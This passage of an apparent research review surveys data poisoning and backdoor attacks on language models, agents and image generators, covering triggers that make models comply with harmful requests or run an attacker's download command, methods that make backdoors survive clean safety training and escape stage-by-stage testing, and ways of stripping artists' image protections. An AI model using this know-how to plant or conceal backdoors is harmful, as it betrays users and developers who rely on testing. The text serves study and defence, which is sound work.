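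An honest majority still prevails when all the judges see the same prompt. If 99 of 100 copies are honest, the opposing gradients balance at m = log 99 ≈ 4.6, which strongly favours refusing. A trigger removes this protection. Suppose the log-odds of refusing rather than complying are u for any harmful request, and u + v when the trigger is present. Clean pairs never contain the trigger, so their gradient with respect to v is zero. Reversed pairs push u and v down, clean pairs push u back up, and v keeps falling until the model complies with triggered requests. Clean pairs also add to the pressure on v, because with a higher u the model fits the reversed pairs less well, which increases the factor scaling their gradient. In a real network the trigger shares weights with the rest of the prompt, so clean pairs offer some resistance, but the same separation let clean data strengthen a backdoor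 in Clarke and colleagues' regression.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that this type of attack can pass from the judges' labels through a reward model into the assistant. Researchers later studied how it combines with poisoning at other stages.

### Poison at two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, each on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison this stage, they added a trigger to some of the harmful requests and replaced the paired refusals with compliant responses. For the preference stage, they used harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic, and reversed the labels on pairs whose prompts contained the trigger.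 They then tested each model on 250 held-out harmful requests.

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole fine-tuning set) gave an attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost all harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced the attack success rate to near zero in all four models.

If the adversary could also reach the preference data, the result was very different. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the DPO experiments came out like this:

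| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Reversed share of DPO pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive and conclude that splitting a fixed 1.5% of poisoned data between stages works better than using it all at one stage. This comparison is loose because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only 22 or 23 examples. They also say that each adversary looks negligible alone, but the attack reaches 92.8% with DPO poison alone. Their finding that a handful of poisoned fine-tuning examples halved the share of reversed pairs needed for complete success, despite having no effect by themselves, is better supported.

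Under PPO, reversing 5% of the labels had almost no effect on models with clean fine-tuning, and poisoned fine-tuning had almost no effect after PPO with clean labels. Combining the two gave the attack a high success rate in the larger models, but it failed in the 1.7-billion-parameter model even when 10% of the labels were reversed.

The PPO objective suggests why. If training reached the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, the new probabilities would be

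p_new(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

so the odds of complying get multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is how much higher the reward model scores compliance than refusal. With Sanderson and colleagues' β of 0.3 and an invented score gap of 3, that factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A poisoned reward model would raise a one-in-a-million chance of complying to only about 2%. A clean reward model with the same gap in the other direction would cut a 90% chance to 0.04%. The adversary therefore needs the earlier poison to make compliance likely and the reversed labels to keep it from being trained away. Real training makes things harder still for an adversary who has only the reward model, because PPO learns from responses the assistant writes, and an assistant that always refuses gives it no compliance to reward.

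DPO doesn't have this obstacle. Each reversed pair contains a compliant response, so the model can learn from it even if it would never have written one. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it separately from other differences between the methods, because Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights under DPO and only a small set of added weights under PPO, with different step sizes.

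### Why testing each stage alone misleads

An attack success rate measures how often the model complies, not how close it comes to complying when it refuses, so two changes that are each too small to show up can together make an attack succeed. Suppose poisoned fine-tuning leaves u at 3 and v at −5. The log-odds of refusing a triggered request are then u + v = −2, and the model complies. Clean DPO raises u to 8 without changing v, so the log-odds rise to 3, the model refuses, and the test does not detect the backdoor. Now suppose reversed DPO labels lower v by 4, while u still ends at 8. If the fine-tuning was clean, the log-odds are 8 − 4 = 4, and the test again detects nothing. If the fine-tuning was also poisoned, v falls to −9, the log-odds are 8 − 9 = −1, and the backdoor works.

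The numbers are invented, but they match Sanderson and colleagues' interpretation of their results, that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. DPO on clean pairs can keep raising u long after the model has started refusing, because at β = 0.1 the log-odds must move by about 22 before the factor on an honest pair falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Testing a three-stage training pipeline by poisoning one stage at a time takes three runs. Testing every combination of poisoned stages takes seven, and some of the four extra runs are important. In a pipeline of fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, Sanderson and colleagues found that a clean DPO stage largely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and reversing 5% of the reward model's labels afterwards did not restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO with the same reversed labels. So a deactivated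 backdoor isn't always easy to revive, and a clean stage between two poisoned ones offers some protection.

The poison must also use the same trigger at both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B one trigger in fine-tuning and another in DPO, a clean reward model scored its responses to harmful requests at an average of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same result as using the DPO trigger alone. A single adversary who can reach both datasets is more plausible than the several independent adversaries the researchers describe, who would be unlikely to choose the same trigger.

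### A backdoor that clean post-training left in place

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an adversary with access only to pretraining data. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens, in about 500,000 short documents. The planted behaviour was for the model, when working as a command-line agent, to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the adversary's server.

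The post-training was entirely clean. It began with fine-tuning on 135,274 examples, half of them about terminal use, plus about 15,000 safety examples. DPO on 9,369 safety pairs followed, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an adversary would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text, any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company could easily type without knowing that it mattered. Both triggers worked to some degree, at very different rates:

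| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text, after fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Same, single attempt | Rare string, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

All these figures except those in the single-attempt column use a measure called Pass@32. The tester runs the agent 32 times on each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if the malicious command appears at least once. The measure is meant to reflect that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the adversary needs only one success. It gives higher figures than ordinary attack success rates, so the figure to compare with Sanderson and colleagues' results is 50.9%.

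Pass@32 alone also does not show how unevenly successes are spread across prompts. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance p of success, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³². One of the 4-billion-weight models ran the command in 4.0% of single attempts with the rare string, which would imply a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The backdoor must therefore have worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

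The growth with model size is easier to interpret here than in Souly and colleagues' experiments because every model trained on the same corpus, with the same number and share of poisoned documents. There, larger models also trained on more clean text, so a change in the result could have come from model size or from dilution of the poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. However, the fixed corpus meant that tokens per weight also differed with size, from 167 for the smallest model to only 25 for the largest. Results also varied widely between training runs, with the three 1.7-billion-weight models ending at ordinary-text success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

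Clean fine-tuning raised the backdoor's measured success rate. Straight after pretraining, the rate for the 4-billion-weight models averaged 30.2% with the ordinary trigger, and was only 1.3% for one of the three. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so it rarely shows the planted behaviour. A developer who tested the pretrained model and found almost none of this behaviour could therefore have missed a backdoor that would appear after fine-tuning.

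Controls make it fairly certain that the poison was responsible. Models trained without it never produced the command, and after post-training the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when no trigger was present. The poisoned models' average score on general benchmarks was within a point of the clean models' score at every model size.

The number of poisoned documents was large, however. With 250, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, none of the models Hu and colleagues tested ran the command after post-training. With 2,500 and the rare string, a single 4-billion-weight model reached a Pass@32 of 1.4%. Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens long, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, and the behaviour was more exact and had to last through post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also found that simple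 behaviour lasts better. Three of its four attacks persisted measurably through fine-tuning and DPO at a poisoned share of 0.1%, while its gibberish attack needed only 0.001%.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

Hu and colleagues' backdoor may have been more durable than Sanderson and colleagues' because it was planted in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but early planting is neither sufficient nor necessary for durability. Hu and colleagues tested two forms of poisoned pretraining data. One was ordinary prose stating the rule that connected trigger and command, and the other was transcripts of an assistant following that rule. With the same poisoned share and clean post-training, the largest model's Pass@32 with the ordinary trigger was 92.7% for the prose but 3.2% for the transcripts. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors were also durable, although they were planted by fine-tuning.

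A better explanation may be whether the clean training covers the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and their clean preference pairs trained it to refuse them. Hu and colleagues' clean data included many ordinary terminal commands and safety conversations, but there is no reason to think any of it contradicted a rule about one company's file paths.

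Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give this idea a mathematical form. If L is the loss on the planted behaviour, G_b its gradient and G_c the gradient of the clean data's loss, then one clean training step of size η changes L approximately as follows:

L_new ≈ L_old − η · (G_b · G_c).

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, L rises and the backdoor weakens. When they are unrelated, the product is near zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. When they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it. The formula describes a single small step, and the directions can change over thousands of steps.

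Zhan and colleagues tested it on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, each with a backdoor that initially had a 100% success rate. The product was negative at the start for all three. After 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates on similar coding tasks, the success rates were 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning then barely changed them, to 7%, 20% and 8%. When the researchers placed the trigger early in the agent's session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is a difference of six cases out of 100. Planting the backdoor had also cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30-billion-weight model could solve from 101 of 300 to 20, which a buyer would probably have noticed.

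The way this kind of reinforcement learning works may explain why it left the backdoor alone. The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write several responses to each task and gives response i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r contains the rewards of all the responses in the group. Training makes responses with positive A_i likelier and those with negative A_i less likely. If the trigger never appears in the clean tasks, the model never writes the malicious command, and no A_i can count against it. Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but Hu and colleagues also used GRPO and saw similarly small changes at this stage.

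Whether safety training removes a backdoor depends on more than coverage. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies an adversary who takes part in a training run shared between several parties. It reports that the misbehaviour still appeared on more than 60% of unsafe prompts after safety training, even though the safety data came from the same collection as the adversary's examples and differed only in using the safe responses. The adversary had to add the backdoor in small steps to get this result. Safety training erased a backdoor added all at once at the beginning, but that backdoor may also have faded during the rest of fine-tuning.

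Adversaries can also prepare for the training they expect. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their 7-billion-weight model before release so that training on ordinary coding data no longer worked against its backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute the fragility of earlier backdoors to the sharp difference between triggered behaviour and the safety examples. They report that reducing this difference lets a backdoor withstand later safety training. Developers therefore can't assume that clean data will remove a carefully designed backdoor just because it removes a cruder one.

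The remaining explanation is that general associations last longer than narrow ones. Hu and colleagues propose that prose teaches the model something like a belief, which it can apply in any format, whereas transcripts teach it a habit that clean conversations overwrite. Their successful backdoor did generalise to new file paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths absent from the poison and 92.2% on paths included in it.

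But their comparison can't show that clean training removed the planted behaviour, because the transcript backdoor never worked. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, it succeeded 0.0% of the time after pretraining and 3.3% after fine-tuning. The behaviour may not have carried over from the chat formats in the poisoned data to the finished agent's different format. If so, a backdoor's generality would matter for whether it reaches the deployed model at all, which is a separate question from how well it withstands contrary training.

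The comparison between the two triggers has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues tested the company-name paths in requests to set up a machine, where running a remote script is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated shell tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

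Of the three explanations, coverage accounts for the most results, though the adversary's method of planting is an important exception. The question remains unsettled because none of these experiments planted the same behaviour in one model during pretraining and in another during fine-tuning, then gave both models identical clean training.

### Poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning

Sanderson and colleagues did not attack GRPO because it can use automatic checks, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution, and so has no preference labels for an adversary to reverse. But an adversary can still poison the training tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the automatic checker untouched and added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming problems.

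Training on the poisoned maths set raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests containing the trigger from 13.9% to 67.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 9.0% to 75.7%. After training on clean maths data alone, the rates were 15.6% and 10.7%. The poison barely changed how much the models' maths improved. The checker tests only whether the answer to the problem is correct, so it can give full reward to a response that also contains harmful material. As in pretraining, the effect depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on the size of the clean dataset.

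Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and through a poisoned reward model. Fine-tuning was the most efficient, needing about 50 samples to match the effect of 200 in reinforcement learning. The poisoned reward model was the least effective, which agrees with Sanderson and colleagues' PPO results. But the reinforcement-learning backdoor generalised much further than the fine-tuning one. With 200 poisoned samples each, they succeeded on 81.9% and 38.9% respectively of tests unlike the poisoned samples, which involved harmful agent tasks and risky code. Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning makes the model memorise particular prompt-response pairs, while reinforcement learning amplifies a range of harmful responses that the model could already produce but rarely did.

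The trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could spot more easily than a short phrase. Even without poisoning, adding it to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with one standard set of harmful requests from 2% to 18%. The poisoned training raised it further to 59%.

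## Image generators and other diffusion models

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models that generate text one token at a time. Diffusion models are trained to remove noise instead, but a few hundred poisoned samples can also teach them a false association if clean examples of the same subject are scarce.

### Learning to predict noise

A training step begins with an image x₀ and its caption c. The training program picks a noise level t at random, draws random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

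x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t runs from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any image). The network receives x_t, t and c and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over images, captions, noise levels and draws of noise:

ℓ(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖².

To make a new image, the program repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, given the user's caption. Stable Diffusion and many other generators work on a compressed representation of the image rather than its pixels.

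Several training images with the same caption could have produced the same noisy mixture. The network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the noise each image implies, weighted by how likely that image is to have produced the mixture. Images with other captions don't enter this average, so the effect of a mislabelled image is diluted mainly by correctly labelled images with the same caption, however large the rest of the dataset is.

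As an illustration with invented numbers, let an image be a single number, +1 for a lighthouse and −1 for a windmill. A dataset of 100 million pairs contains 2,000 lighthouses with the caption "lighthouse", and an adversary adds 500 windmills with that caption. At a noise level where x_t = 0.6·x₀ + 0.8·ε, the network sees the mixture 0.2. If the image was a lighthouse, the noise was (0.2 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.5. If it was a windmill, the noise was (0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 1. Normally distributed noise is about 1.46 times as likely to be near −0.5 as near 1, so the windmills get a weight of

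500 / (500 + 1.46 · 2,000) ≈ 0.15,

and the best prediction is 0.85 · (−0.5) + 0.15 · 1 ≈ −0.28, instead of −0.5. With 200,000 honest lighthouses it would be −0.497, which is almost unchanged. The poison is about 0.0005% of the dataset in both cases. A model that fitted the smaller set of lighthouses perfectly would draw a windmill for one lighthouse prompt in five. Real networks use the same weights for every caption, so the separation between captions is never this clean.

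### Poisoning one concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found that more than 92% of the nouns they checked appeared in under 0.04% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images. They then trained a diffusion model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 related images per concept. Adding 500 mislabelled images, such as cats with captions about dogs, made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier. Adding 1,000 raised this to 92%.

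The averaging argument implies only about 18% for 500 mislabelled images (500/2,760 ≈ 0.18). Part of the gap may arise because the count of 2,260 includes images of related concepts as well as those that name the concept itself. Shan and colleagues also point out that clean pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel, while an adversary can choose pictures that all move the weights in the same direction.

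Their full attack, Nightshade, uses this consistency and hides the mismatch. A poisoned sample looks like an ordinary picture of a dog and has a correct caption, but small changes to its pixels make the model's internal representation resemble that of a cat. With about 50 such images, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time, whereas unpoisoned models produced the wrong thing less than 8% of the time. The number of poisoned images needed was proportional to the amount of honest data on related concepts, averaging about 2% of it. This supports the earlier suggestion about language models that poison has to compete with honest data containing the same cue.

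The best-known result is that about 100 images can corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL. Shan and colleagues showed this by updating finished large models on 100,000 new pairs plus the poison, not by training from scratch. The models had already seen an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, while an update with the same mix would contain only about 160 per concept. If the 2% rule held for training from scratch at full size, the adversary would need nearly 20,000 images. But developers often update existing models, and the damage can last. One model poisoned with 500 samples still had an 84% attack success rate after training on another 200,000 clean samples.

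The damage also spread to neighbouring concepts. When Shan and colleagues added 100 poisoned samples to Stable Diffusion XL's training data, the attack success rate was 85% for the targeted concept, 76% for its closest neighbours, 22% for more distant ones and 5% for most of the vocabulary. So rewording a prompt from "dog" to "puppy" does little to avoid the attack. Attacking 250 concepts at once degraded the model's images in general, and its score for matching images to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. That attack still used 100 poisoned samples per concept, but this came to 25,000 in total, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

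### A visible patch, with ordinary training

Many earlier backdoors in diffusion models required the adversary to change the loss or the noise as well as the data. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, changed only the dataset. They used ImageNette, a set of images of ten kinds of object. They put a visible patch on images of things other than garbage trucks, captioned these images as garbage trucks, and trained Stable Diffusion on the dataset in the normal way.

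With 10% of the dataset poisoned, the model generated 1,000 images for the garbage-truck caption. Of these, 54% had the patch but showed something other than a garbage truck, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the patch, and 26.1% were normal. The model produced patched garbage trucks even though no genuine garbage truck in its training data had a patch. For other captions, image quality was almost the same as in a clean model. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, for which lower is better, was 22.88 with one patch and 22.94 with another, compared with 22.91 without poison.

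Pan and colleagues describe the patch trigger's frequent appearance as amplification, because 73.4% is much more than 10%. The fairer comparison is with the training images that had the same caption. ImageNette's ten classes are of similar size, so roughly half of the images captioned as garbage trucks would have had the patch. The amplification is therefore closer to 1.5-fold than to sevenfold.

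They argue that the effect can also help defenders. Existing detectors of poisoned images worked better on the model's output than on its training set in all 54 comparisons they report, although the improvement ranged from substantial to negligible. A developer can run a detector on the output to find out whether the dataset is poisoned, but this does not identify the poisoned training images.

The other benefit is for people who train image classifiers. At a poisoning share of 1%, most of the patched images the generator produced matched their captions, so the generator had in effect corrected the labels. A classifier trained on the original poisoned data had an attack success rate of 87.1%, while one trained on generated images had a rate of 0.65%. Training on generated images also reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 96.9%. At a 5% share, however, the attack success rate with generated images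 was 55.6%. With another dataset and patch, even at a 1% share, training on generated images lowered the rate only from 83.0% to 47.7%, and accuracy fell from 99.8% to 91.0%. The method can protect a classifier in favourable conditions, but the generator remains poisoned.

The dataset-only attack may also evade some defences that inspect a finished generator. Elijah, a 2024 method cited in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), removes backdoors from image generators by exploiting unusual distributions during denoising, without needing real clean images. Pan and colleagues note that attacks which alter the noise distribution are relatively easy to detect by looking for a shift in it. An adversary who changes only images and captions does not alter the noise, so this check may find nothing.

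### Normal features in an abnormal combination

Poison can also change how often two features occur together while each remains as common as before. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, give an example from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with labels for facial features. The adversary replaces men without high cheekbones with women without them, and replaces an equal number of women with high cheekbones with men who have them:

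| Share of photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |
| Men without high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
| Men with high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |

Men make up 42% of the photographs and people with high cheekbones make up 45%, both before and after the alteration. But the correlation between being male and having high cheekbones, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises from about −0.25 to about 0.94. If a hospital trained a model on synthetic patient images altered in this way, the model could learn a false link between a diagnosis and one sex.

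Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, poisoning raised the correlation between being male and having high cheekbones in the generated faces from −0.14 to 0.44. In a diffusion model, it raised the correlation only from −0.06 to 0.16. This is weak evidence that diffusion models are more robust, because the clean diffusion model had reproduced only about a quarter of the association in the real data. Errors by the classifiers that labelled the generated faces may also have hidden part of the effect.

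The clean and poisoned models had nearly identical FID scores. FID runs both real and generated images through a network trained on everyday photographs and compares the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ),

where μ is the average of the features, Σ records how they vary together, and r and g stand for real and generated. Because of Σ, the score does depend on which features occur together. But developers usually take the "real" images from their own training set. If that set is poisoned, a model that copies the false association accurately gets a good score. Even against clean images, a change in one pair of attributes could be lost in a single number that summarises a large number of features. Scores that judge one image at a time, such as how well it matches its prompt, cannot detect the change at all, since every individual image is normal.

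The attack's main weakness is that it has to replace a large share of the dataset. The example in the table replaces 58%, and in a separate test on the GAN the shift became statistically significant only when more than 10% was replaced. Mohus and colleagues put the practical limit of their method at 20%, because the replacements came from photographs they had held back.

They propose, but have not tested, a defence that measures the association between every pair of labelled features, flags the most extreme pairs and resamples the data to make those features independent. They call checking every pair infeasible in practice, which seems too pessimistic for labelled features, because CelebA's 40 labels give only 780 pairs. Unlabelled features are a harder problem, and so are true associations that are stronger than the false one.

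### Backdoors in diffusion models that write text

Masked diffusion language models apply the same approach to text. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens behind a mask symbol, and the model predicts them from the tokens still visible. The loss is

ℓ(θ) = E [ w(t) · Σ over hidden positions i of − log p_θ(xᵢ | visible text, t) ],

where t sets how much of the text is hidden and w(t) is a weight for that level. To write, the model starts from a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps, in no fixed order.

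Ordinary data poisoning puts the trigger and the planted text into some training passages without changing the masking. Cao and colleagues argue that this makes an unreliable backdoor. A likely reason is that the mask often hides the trigger along with the text the model should associate with it. Their attack also corrupts the masking. In poisoned passages, some hidden positions show the trigger instead of the mask symbol, so the model learns to treat the trigger as a second kind of blank and fill it with the planted text. Clean passages still use the normal mask, and the model's ordinary writing changes little.

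On a model with 139 million weights, the altered-masking attack succeeded almost every time with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded at least 95% of the time at every length of planted text tested, while ordinary poisoning succeeded 1.6% of the time for one token and 53% for 36 tokens. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, the altered-masking attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the share of ordinary answers that a grading model accepted fell only from 85.3% to 82.0%.

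An outsider who can only publish web pages cannot carry out this attack, because the attacker has to control the training procedure and then persuade someone to use the finished model. Ordinary poisoning produced weak results, which is slightly reassuring for developers who train their own diffusion models. However, Cao and colleagues designed that baseline themselves, and a specialist in poisoning might do better.

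Defences applied to the prompt did poorly. Paraphrasing each question lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 94.9%, but cut the share of acceptable answers from 82.8% to 66.4%. Randomly deleting less than 10% of the words usually left the attack success rate above 90%, and deleting more made even a clean model noticeably worse. Cao and colleagues also report that their backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean text for longer than an ordinary one.

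### Artists' perturbations and their removal

Security researchers call anyone who manipulates training data an adversary, but many of the people who do this to images are artists trying to keep their work out of unlicensed training. They can ask developers not to collect it, but they cannot enforce the request or check whether a developer has complied. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade to deter developers from ignoring such requests, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same team, is meant only to hinder people who fine-tune a model on one artist's pictures to imitate that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) reported over 740,000 downloads by June of that year, and warned that older, unprotected pictures would remain usable and that the protection might not be future-proof.

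*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) describes a simple way to remove Glaze's changes by adding noise to a picture and then running it through a model that enlarges and sharpens images. An updated version of Glaze offered no better protection against this method.

Nightshade was more resistant to the filters its creators tried. They removed images with the highest training loss, images that matched their captions poorly, and images with unusual gradients. They also replaced every caption with a machine-written one. The first two methods each caught 47% of the poisoned samples while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Removing the flagged samples lowered the attack success rate by less than five percentage points, because more than enough poisoned samples remained.

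Those filters looked for general signs of poisoning. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, instead used the public protection tools to make as many examples as they needed, and trained a detector on them. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean images in the test. It also estimates the change that the tool made to each picture. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the program can then simply subtract the estimate:

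cleaned image = protected image − estimated perturbation.

This works because the tools leave patterns that are more regular than the pictures beneath them.

A more recent method removes protection without training on protected images. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a short instruction to clean them. This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and did better than specialised removal methods, including LightShed, in the four studies that compared them. The studies covered art, watermarks and protection against deepfakes. For art, they tested Mist, another tool against style imitation, but not Nightshade. Larger and newer models removed more of the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design perturbations that would withstand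 their method, but failed.

Artists are in the weaker position because they have to choose a protection when they publish a picture, while anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a better removal tool. Nightshade can still work if developers discard the pictures they detect instead of cleaning them, since the artists wanted those pictures left out of training. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the work was meant to show the need for more resilient protection designed around artists, but a removal tool is just as useful to someone who wants to train on their pictures without permission.

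Model developers can also use these removal methods as defences against poisoning. LightShed's results apply to tools that anyone can download and study. An adversary who keeps the method private provides no examples for training a detector, so the 99.98% figure is weak evidence about that case. Passing every picture through an editing model doesn't require such examples, but cleaning 600 million pictures would take about 19 years of processor time, assuming one second per picture. It may also damage honest data, and stronger cleaning can alter details such as a person's face. Pleimling and colleagues also worked with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Cleaning wouldn't help against the patient-image example, where every picture is genuine and only the selection is false.

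## Learning from users after release

In the experiments described so far, the adversary's material was in the dataset before training began. A service that uses online learning never has a finished dataset, because it trains each new model on users' conversations with the current one, and anyone with an account can take part in those conversations. Several companies now train large products this way, at intervals from months to about two hours.

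### From a user's reaction to new weights

The operator of such a service logs what users do, selects the logs worth training on, turns them into a training signal, updates the weights and releases the result. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a very short version of this cycle. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions programmers accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

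0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time and suppresses the rest. The direction of each update is

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s) ],

where s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the model's probability of making it, R is the reward and J is the average reward. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model that is being updated. After each step, Cursor has to release the new weights and collect fresh reactions before it can take the next one, so the method itself calls for short intervals. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

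Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. If automatic test suites then find no significant regressions, it releases the new version, which can happen as often as every five hours.

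A badly chosen rule for selecting training examples can cause problems even without an adversary. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because those calls were never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Meta's process is slower and relies more on paid staff. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta filters conversations for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then rank alternative responses, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplies the main signal. Meta tried five kinds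 of user reaction as additional signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used these only to choose examples for fine-tuning, because it found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

Other research proposes different signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions, which are sparse but correlate with long-term satisfaction and are easy to interpret. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. After seeing a complaint, the model can often give a better answer, and training moves the original answer towards that one. A dishonest user could probably control training more through a message than through a rating, because a message can specify what the better answer should contain.

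The products differ widely in how often they change:

| Product | What users contribute | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work | As little as 5 hours |
| Meta's AI characters | Conversations, thumbs-up, continued chats | Roughly one to two months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | Five major updates in about a year |

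The last row comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that went wrong. Jain adds that most providers release a new model only every few months and train on fixed datasets or on labels from paid workers.

### Stored memory is a different kind of learning

A chatbot can appear to learn from a user without any change to its weights. Many assistants save notes about the user, such as a preference for vegetarian food, and add them to later prompts. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that an improvement based on feedback in the prompt disappears when the feedback is removed. A false note therefore affects only conversations that include it, just as an altered document in retrieval-augmented generation affects only responses that use it. But if many users share one memory, a false note can reach all of them.

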